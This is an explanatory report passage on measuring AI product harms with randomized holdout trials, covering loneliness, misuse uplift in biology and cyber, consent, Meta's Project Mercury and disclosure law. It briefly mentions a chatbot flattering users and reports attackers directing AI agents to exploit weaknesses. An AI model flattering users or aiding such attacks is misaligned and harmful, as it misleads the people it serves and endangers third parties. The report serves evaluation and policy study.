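A fuller design randomizes people twice, first to train with or without AI and then, within each group, to take the final test with or without it. If, among people who take the test with AI, those who trained with it do worse than those who trained without it, their training has made them worse at using or checking it. Putting deliberate mistakes in some of the AI's answers would make this easier to detect.

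If people are tested minutes after losing access to the AI, their scores reflect surprise and frustration as well as lost practice. Testing them a week later should mostly avoid the effects of surprise and frustration. Warning people beforehand also reduces the surprise, but it may make them study harder.

### A checklist for harm outcomes

1. **Define the harm before the test.** The company should write down what it will measure, when, and how large an increase would stop a launch. If expert testers have a vague worry, it should turn that worry into an outcome. OpenAI could have asked graders who didn't know which version they were reading to score its answers for flattery. The company should also commit in advance to publishing the result, a matter that a later section discusses with Meta's Project Mercury.

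2. **Measure it the same way in both groups.** Both groups should get the same survey or test on the same day, with the same payment for completing it, including people who have stopped using the product. Any rule for excluding people should use only information from before the assignment.

3. **Keep measuring after access ends.** Unaided skill is visible only when people work without AI, and some effects take time to appear. In the deactivation experiment, the treatment group felt more competent and more in control of their lives two weeks after the break, although neither difference had been significant when it ended.

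4. **Report results for vulnerable users.** The company should identify them before the test, for instance from earlier loneliness or heavy use, and compare vulnerable people who have the product with vulnerable people who do not. Guingrich and Graziano instead compared vulnerable and other people within the chatbot group, which does not measure the chatbot's effect on either. Averages over everyone can hide serious harm. If a chatbot makes 1% of users lonelier by two standard deviations and does not affect the rest, the average rises by only 0.02, and a test would need about 39,000 people per group to detect it. If the company can identify in advance a tenth of users that includes everyone at risk, the average effect among them is 0.2, and about 400 per group would be enough.

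## Misuse and harm to people outside the test

In the trials described so far, researchers looked for harm among the people assigned to groups. But when a fraudster uses a chatbot to write to strangers, or a hacker uses a coding agent to break into a hospital, the victims may never have used the product. Withholding the product from a random 1% of users does not protect them, because attackers among the other 99% can still reach them. Both groups would suffer about equally, so comparing them would show no harm, however much the product had caused.

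### Why a holdout misses attackers

A company could instead compare how much harm the users in each group do to others, but it would find very few attackers to compare. Suppose 100 of a product's 100 million users are able and willing to carry out a serious attack. A 1% holdout would include one of them on average and would have a 37% chance of including none (0.99¹⁰⁰). Attackers also hide who they are. One whose account lands in the holdout can open another, which has a 99% chance of getting access, or switch to a rival's model or a free one. The company can seldom link a theft or break-in to the account used to plan it.

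Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Such records show what detected attackers tried to do, but they leave out anyone who avoided detection and anything the banned users later did with another model.

A company could get more attackers into its test by identifying suspects and giving a random half of them access. That would be indefensible, because the company would knowingly help likely attackers harm people who never agreed to the risk. Delaying bans for a random half of suspects would amount to the same experiment.

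### What a rise in attacks shows

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were using software designed to test defences by directing AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses. They ran it on "cheap, capable open models" or bought access to models from illegal resellers, so a holdout at any one AI company would have missed many of the attackers.

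These reports show that attackers use AI agents against real organizations in several sectors. Like other incident reports, they do not show how many of the attacks happened because of AI. The NCSC found that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, so people might have carried out some of the same attacks by hand, though more slowly.

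Suppose a country used to have 100 attacks a month, none of them using AI, and now has 150, of which 90 use AI. AI could have added anywhere from none to all of those 90, depending on how many the attackers would have carried out by other means. The increase of 50 isn't enough to determine how many AI added, because the number of attacks might have risen or fallen anyway.

Counts also depend on what investigators notice. The NCSC says the new tools are "noisy" and easy to detect, so its count of AI-assisted attacks may be more complete than its count of others. One kind of attack can also become more common without the total rising. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that the NCSC was handling four nationally significant incidents a week in spring 2026, about as many as the previous October, but that most now came from foreign governments rather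 than criminals. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that as late as November 3, officials said software companies were fixing far more flaws but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The NCSC's view that AI is helping attackers is still plausible, since its staff investigate the incidents.

### Testing stand-ins for attackers

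A human uplift study replaces the attackers with volunteers and the attack with something safe:

1. Recruit people who resemble the attackers of concern, such as beginners with no laboratory experience.
2. Randomly give some of them an AI model and the others only the internet.
3. Set a harmless task that requires similar skills, and have graders score the results without knowing who had the model.

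Researchers also have to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. A trial with safeguards measures what the released product contributes, while one without them measures what the model could contribute if an attacker got past them. A trial with three groups (no model, the model with safeguards, and the model without them) could measure how much of the uplift the safeguards remove.

The task has to be safe, which makes it less realistic. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues raised this problem about a cybersecurity study.

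### What the biology trials found

Most of the public evidence on misuse concerns biology. Early trials were tiny. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI developers, lists only one such trial. In it, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. By the formula given earlier, a trial with two groups of nine can reliably detect only an effect of about 1.3 standard deviations or more.

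Three later trials are more informative. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested beginners in a real laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested beginners on biology problems at a computer. In April 2026, Anthropic published a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training wrote a laboratory plan, with or without its model Claude Mythos Preview.

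| Trial | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 beginners, 8 weeks | Several mid-2025 models and the internet, or the internet alone | 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without completed the three core tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 beginners, up to 13 hours a task | Several 2025 models, or the internet alone | Accuracy about 17% with AI and 5% without |
| Anthropic | 28 biologists, 16 hours each | Mythos Preview (12 people), Claude Opus 4.6 (10) or the internet alone (6) | 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6, out of a possible 18 |

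In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on a benchmark of troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), but nobody knew whether a beginner could turn such answers into working experiments. The laboratory trial tested this by having participants work alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. The models' safety filters were off, and graders did not know who had used AI.

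Nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. The 95% interval on the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40% with AI and 19% without. They calculate that, with success rates as low as those observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

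Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In the easiest core task, growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without (p = 0.059 in a test that looked only for improvement). The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

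A later reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that some of the failures came from bad advice. In one task, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials, but the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, and that the models had often given incorrect advice. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. Clumsy technique had seemed to be the main obstacle when the 12 successes were compared with all 56 requests. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so 41% probably overestimates how often everyone would have succeeded with good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The null result should therefore not reassure anyone about current models, though it would take a new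 trial to measure how much more they help.

The gain in the computer-based trial was much clearer. Accuracy rose from 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, an increase of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe participants with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order instead of a random one, which makes this part of the study less reliable.

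Participants did no better with AI on one long task, averaging 0.53 with it and 0.58 without. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which may have left less for AI to add, but they had also left out part of the instructions by mistake. If the paper explains the result, the same model could help attackers by very different amounts, depending on what they already have.

Anthropic's trial involved more skilled people, but its groups were small. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical errors, while an earlier group using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, which shows how far chance or different conditions can move such averages. A plan with fewer critical errors needs less fixing, but a single one is enough to make it fail, and every plan had at least one.

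### From a task to harm in the world

To get from uplift on a task to harm in the world, an analyst needs several more numbers. Let N be the number of attempts in a year, p the share that would succeed if nobody tried to stop them, and g the share of those that get past defences. Using 1 for a world with the model and 0 for a world without it:

extra successful attacks = N₁p₁g₁ − N₀p₀g₀

Multiplying by the average damage per attack gives the extra harm. The table applies the formula to an invented kind of fraud, in which a trial finds that a model raises p from 5% to 10%.

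| What else is true | Frauds without the model | Frauds with the model | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 1,000 × 5% × 20% = 10 | 1,000 × 10% × 20% = 20 | 10 |
| The model doubles the number of attempts | 1,000 × 5% × 20% = 10 | 2,000 × 10% × 20% = 40 | 30 |
| A rival's model would raise p to 9% anyway | 1,000 × 9% × 20% = 18 | 1,000 × 10% × 20% = 20 | 2 |
| Banks respond by halving g | 1,000 × 5% × 20% = 10 | 1,000 × 10% × 10% = 10 | 0 |

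The trial measures only p₀ and p₁, and only for volunteers doing a substitute task. The analyst has to assume or separately estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how well defences would work and how much damage each attack would do. The measured p₀ may be too low, because the control group in the laboratory trial had no AI, whereas a real attacker could use a rival's model. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require participants to carry out the tasks as one continuous process, so its success rates cover only part of what an attacker would have to do.

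Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The typical respondent gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. When asked to imagine that a future trial had found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, the typical respondent raised this to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory roughly doubled the estimated risk. These estimates are informed opinions rather than measurements, and the same respondents had predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core laboratory tasks, about five times the true figure.

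A trial that detects no uplift on one task does not rule out uplift on others. If a model helps with only one of five ways to commit a crime, trials of the other four will detect no uplift, but criminals can choose the fifth. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so a beginner's failure at a difficult procedure may be weak evidence about the easier ones. A result for beginners also does not show how much the model would help experts, who can recognize its mistakes.

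### Randomizing protection instead of access

Randomizing who gets help with an attack would be unethical, so researchers can instead randomize who gets help defending against one. The designs below are proposals, with invented numbers.

A government agency could offer free security monitoring to small organizations. If it had too few staff to serve every applicant immediately, it could choose the first ones by lottery and compare their losses with those of the applicants still waiting. Suppose 2% of organizations normally suffer a serious break-in each year and the monitoring halves that rate. By the earlier formula for proportions, the agency would need about 2,300 organizations per group, which is feasible. It would have to count break-ins through something like insurance claims, because monitoring also reveals attacks that would otherwise go unnoticed.

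Interference is a bigger problem, because attackers may move on to unprotected targets. Suppose attackers would normally break into 100 of 2,000 organizations. When half of the organizations are protected, attackers break into 20 protected and 80 unprotected ones. The protection appears to prevent three quarters of break-ins, but the total is still 100. The agency could detect this by protecting different shares of organizations in different industries, as the French job placement experiment did with local labour markets. That works only if attackers tend to stay within an industry, and many do not. Even then, the trial would measure how well the protection works, not how much AI contributes to attacks.

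An AI company could also phase in a new misuse safeguard in random order, by account or by country, and measure how often the safeguard stops harmful requests and how often it wrongly refuses legitimate ones. The company would learn much less about harm to victims, because attackers could move to accounts or countries that did not yet have the safeguard, and their victims could be anywhere. A random order is defensible only if the company cannot introduce the safeguard everywhere at once or does not know whether it works. If the company already has good evidence that a safeguard prevents serious harm, delaying it to run a comparison would expose people to that harm, much as delaying the bans would.

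## Consent, and who controls the results

Most holdout tests have lower stakes than one that delays a safeguard against serious harm. But any test may leave some people worse off, and those people often don't know they are taking part. Whether a test is acceptable depends on what the company already knew, what people agreed to and what happens to the results.

### When withholding or supplying an AI is defensible

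Medical researchers justify random assignment by equipoise, meaning real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. The same reasoning applies to AI, provided the uncertainty is about the net effect. Teachers may be sure that a chatbot saves students time without knowing whether the students learn more. Results from the AI tutor trials described earlier ranged from a clear gain to a loss, so researchers running a similar trial could not be confident beforehand which group would get the worse option.

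Limited capacity is a separate justification. Even if everyone expects a product to help, a lottery is a fair way to allocate it when there isn't enough, as with Microsoft's first Copilot licences. That justification ends when the shortage does, and it doesn't apply if the company created the shortage to get a control group.

Consent matters most when a trial exposes people to a new risk or takes away something they rely on. Giving a companion chatbot to lonely people might make them lonelier, and removing an AI that describes images could leave a blind user unable to work. Participants in such trials should know that chance will decide their group, that they can leave without penalty, what they might lose and how long the trial lasts. Participants' consent can't justify harm to outsiders, such as fraud victims, who didn't agree to it.

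Researchers also need a rule for stopping early, which they should set in advance because repeated checks produce false alarms. If a product has no effect, and researchers check the results at five equal intervals and stop whenever the t-statistic passes 1.96 in either direction, they will stop by mistake about 14% of the time instead of 5%. Raising the threshold to 2.41 at every check lowers the risk to 5%. A company could reasonably use the higher threshold for benefits and the lower one for harms. It would then have about a 7% risk of a false alarm about harm, which is worth accepting to end a harmful trial sooner.

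### Routine experiments without individual consent

Facebook did not ask the people in its no-ads holdout for permission. The best defence of such tests is that a company can usually change its product for everyone without asking anyone. Trying the change on 1% of users first exposes fewer people to a mistake, so a rule that banned the test but allowed the launch would not protect users. Asking for consent would also weaken the evidence, because people who agree differ from people who refuse, and people who know which group they are in may report the effects they expect. Tests without individual consent may give the most reliable evidence of harm.

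The best argument against these tests is that accepting a changing product is not the same as agreeing to be a research subject. In January 2012, Facebook ran an experiment on 689,003 people, showing some of them fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones to see whether the mood of their own posts would change. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported tiny effects in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. The journal later expressed concern that participants had not been able to give informed consent or opt out. In such an experiment, the company alone judges the risk, and people who would have refused never get the chance. If the company also keeps the results private, the public learns nothing from the risk that users bore.

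Both arguments have merit, and together they support allowing some tests without individual consent. A company can defend such a test if it could responsibly launch either version, the risks are small, users can opt out of experiments in general, and the company publishes what it learns about harm. Tests that aim to change people's moods, or that single out vulnerable users, need individual consent.

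### Withholding a safeguard believed to work

In the invented scam-warning test described earlier, the company withheld the warning from 2,000 people it knew were at risk, and about 20 of them lost their money as a result.

If the company knew only that its classifier detected scams accurately, it could not be sure that the warning would help. People might ignore it, or become too trusting of messages that carried no warning. A short test would then be defensible, especially if the company repaid the losses of people it had left unwarned. It could also put 10% of flagged users in the control group instead of half. It would then need about 11,100 flagged users for the same precision, but only 1,110 would go unwarned, and about 11 of those would lose money as a result.

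If earlier trials have shown that warnings work, the control group should get the best existing warning, and the company should test whether a new one is better. The same applies whenever the harm is irreversible. For example, when users may be at risk of suicide, the company should compare only responses that clinicians consider adequate. This comparison can't measure how much the safeguard helps compared with having none, but the company doesn't need to know that to choose between two good responses.

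### Project Mercury

Project Mercury, a deactivation study that Meta ran with the survey company Nielsen, produced a result that was unwelcome to Meta. The study became public in November 2025 through a court filing by US school districts that were suing Meta and other social media companies.

According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), the filing quotes internal documents about a study in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. One researcher wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee compared keeping quiet about the results to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. The plaintiffs selected these quotations, and the underlying documents were not public at the time.

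The school districts allege that Meta ended the work because it disliked the findings, which it dismissed internally as tainted by the "existing media narrative". They also allege that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, says that the company stopped because the method was flawed. In posts quoted by LegalReader, Stone describes the study as a pilot to find out whether a new design could overcome expectation effects, and says that it could not. On this account, the study showed only that people who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better without it. (Stone dates the study to 2019, the filing to 2020.)

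Expectation effects are a serious problem for any deactivation study, as the ChatGPT experiment showed. But the pattern Stone describes has two explanations. People may have felt better because they expected to, or they may have thought Facebook was bad for them because it was. Meta could have tried to separate these explanations in a further study. The flaw is therefore a better reason for caution about the result than for ending the research.

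The finding was also not unusual. In a chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026), Haidt and Rausch, who argue that social media harms adolescents, count Project Mercury as a randomized trial that supports their case. They also cite an analysis of 32 trials in which cutting back on social media reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations. An earlier analysis of 27 studies, which they criticize, found an average benefit of 0.09, with a confidence interval that included zero. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), a team that included Meta employees, found that giving up Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 US election improved an index of emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations. Meta allowed this unfavourable result to be published, which is evidence that it doesn't suppress all such results but doesn't explain why it ended Project Mercury.

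Insurance Journal's account doesn't give the number of participants or the effect sizes, so readers can't weigh the study against the others. Preregistration, in which researchers deposit a dated plan with an outside registry before they collect data, would have helped settle the dispute. If Meta had stated in such a plan how it would decide whether the design had overcome expectation effects, outsiders could now check whether the pilot failed by that standard.

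The courts have not resolved the matter. Meta lost jury trials in New Mexico and Los Angeles in March 2026, and TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms* reports that the evidence included the halted study. In June, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let a case brought by 29 states go to trial (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The order cites many internal documents but treats the harm to teenagers as a disputed question for a jury.

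Meta settled before that jury could decide. In August, the company agreed to pay 52 attorneys general up to $17.1 billion and admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The first school district due for trial had already settled with Meta and three other companies for about $27 million, also without an admission of liability (Carrier Management, 2026). Other suits by school districts and individuals continue. Meta is contesting the New Mexico judgments and plans to appeal a $25 billion penalty from a separate case there (Rijo, 2026, *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*). No court is reported to have ruled on why Meta ended Project Mercury.

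### Who runs the test

| Arrangement | What it can observe | What it can conceal or miss |
|---|---|---|
| Company alone | Everyone assigned, complete usage records, effects over years | The existence of the test, unwelcome outcomes, changes to the analysis |
| Company with academics | The records the company shares, often combined with surveys | Questions the company refuses to study, data it keeps back, other product changes during the test |
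| Independent researchers with consenting users | Volunteers' answers, and what software on their devices records | The product's internal decisions, and people who refuse or drop out. The researchers can also leave their own results unpublished |

A company acting alone has the best data and the most control over what becomes public. Sattizahn, a safety researcher in Meta's virtual reality division, testified that a company lawyer was present "at every single stage of research" and had the final say on how it was done (MLex, 2026). In defense of keeping research internal, a senior Meta analyst testified that published user research would be misinterpreted, as had happened after a famous leak (Law360, *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*).

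Selective publication can mislead even when every published study is sound. Suppose a chatbot raises loneliness by 0.05 standard deviations, and each of the company's tests has a standard error of 0.05. If the company publishes only the half of its tests with the most favourable results, the published average will be about

0.05 − 0.05 × √(2/π) = 0.01

which is a fifth of the true effect.

Joint studies reduce this risk if the academics have a contractual right to publish whatever they find. But they still depend on the company to tell them what else it is changing, as Meta's emergency measures during the 2020 Facebook experiment show. Independent researchers don't need the company's permission to publish. The browser-extension study of AI Overviews measured lost clicks without Google's data, though only for volunteers using Chrome on a computer.

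Giving an outsider access does not guarantee disclosure either. Meta's settlement lets an independent auditor see raw data and internal documents. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to giving outsiders access to company experiments. Its strictest rules cover online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request these companies' internal data to study systemic risks, including serious harm to mental wellbeing. The Commission's 2025 rules for these requests list A/B test results as an example of data researchers can ask for.

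An approved researcher could therefore request the results of an existing holdout, but would first have to know or guess that it existed. The company could also ask the regulator to change the request in order to protect trade secrets or security. The Act requires companies to assess their risks every year but does not make them run randomized tests. A separate chatbot comes under these rules only if the Commission designates it.

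California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois also requires annual independent audits from 2028. These laws are mainly about catastrophes. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That definition excludes small harms spread across many people, such as a chatbot making millions of users slightly lonelier.

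None of these four laws requires a company to run a holdout test. If a company runs one, the three state laws do not require it to publish the results. The European law does not specifically require publication either, but it can require the company to share the results with regulators, or with approved researchers who ask.

### Should governments require tests?

Arturo Béjar, a former child safety leader at Meta, told Bansal and Hendrix that harm to young people "must be independently measured". A law could pursue that aim for AI by requiring companies to launch major products in random order and keep a holdout for a fixed period, or by requiring them to publish every test that measures harm.

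A government-mandated holdout would make some people wait for a useful product. Randomizing who gets the product first is easier to justify when the company would launch in stages anyway. Companies could also comply by running tests too small to detect much, so a regulator would have to specify the outcomes to measure and the smallest harm that a test must be able to rule out. Even then, people in the holdout could use a rival's chatbot, and the test would miss harm to people who aren't part of it.

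Requiring companies to publish their tests could also discourage them from testing. Internal research helped plaintiffs build their cases against Meta, so other companies already have a reason not to look for harm. If a law required companies to publish only the tests they chose to run, the safest choice would be to run none. A duty to publish works best alongside a duty to test for a few named harms. The duty to publish should also cover competitors, so that no company suffers for being the only one to measure. Meta's settlement takes a similar approach to product restrictions, some of which become stricter only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent ones.

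### What a credible report must contain

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines under five principles. The table applies the principles to a trial of whether a chatbot makes people lonelier.

| Principle | What it asks | What the report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Does the outcome measure what matters? | The loneliness questions, and why they are better evidence than ratings or time spent |
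| Internal validity | Did access cause the difference? | How chance assigned people, how many in each group used any AI, who dropped out, and when the model changed |
| External validity | To whom does the result apply? | Who took part, who refused, which model they used and for what |
| Statistical conclusion validity | Is the evidence precise enough? | An interval for every planned outcome, the number of outcomes, and the smallest harm the trial could rule out |
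| Transparency, repeatability and verification | Can others check it? | The dated plan, every departure from it, and where to find the data and code |

The guidelines also define four levels of openness and call for higher levels for stronger causal claims. At the first level, researchers disclose whether they followed practices such as preregistration. At the second, they share the plan, data and code. At the third, an independent party confirms that the plan predates the data and that the code produces the published results. At the fourth, others check whether the finding holds when they repeat the analysis, try a different one or collect new data. Checking is worthwhile even when nobody suspects dishonesty, because about a quarter of articles in fields that require data and code sharing contain significant coding errors.

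A report on a deployed AI should also cover what participants knew and agreed to, the stopping rule, and who could delay or block publication. A company often can't release people's conversations, but it can publish totals for each group and let an outside auditor run the analysis on the original records. If the company may later withdraw a commercial model, it should also keep the prompts, settings and logs, because nobody could repeat the trial without them.
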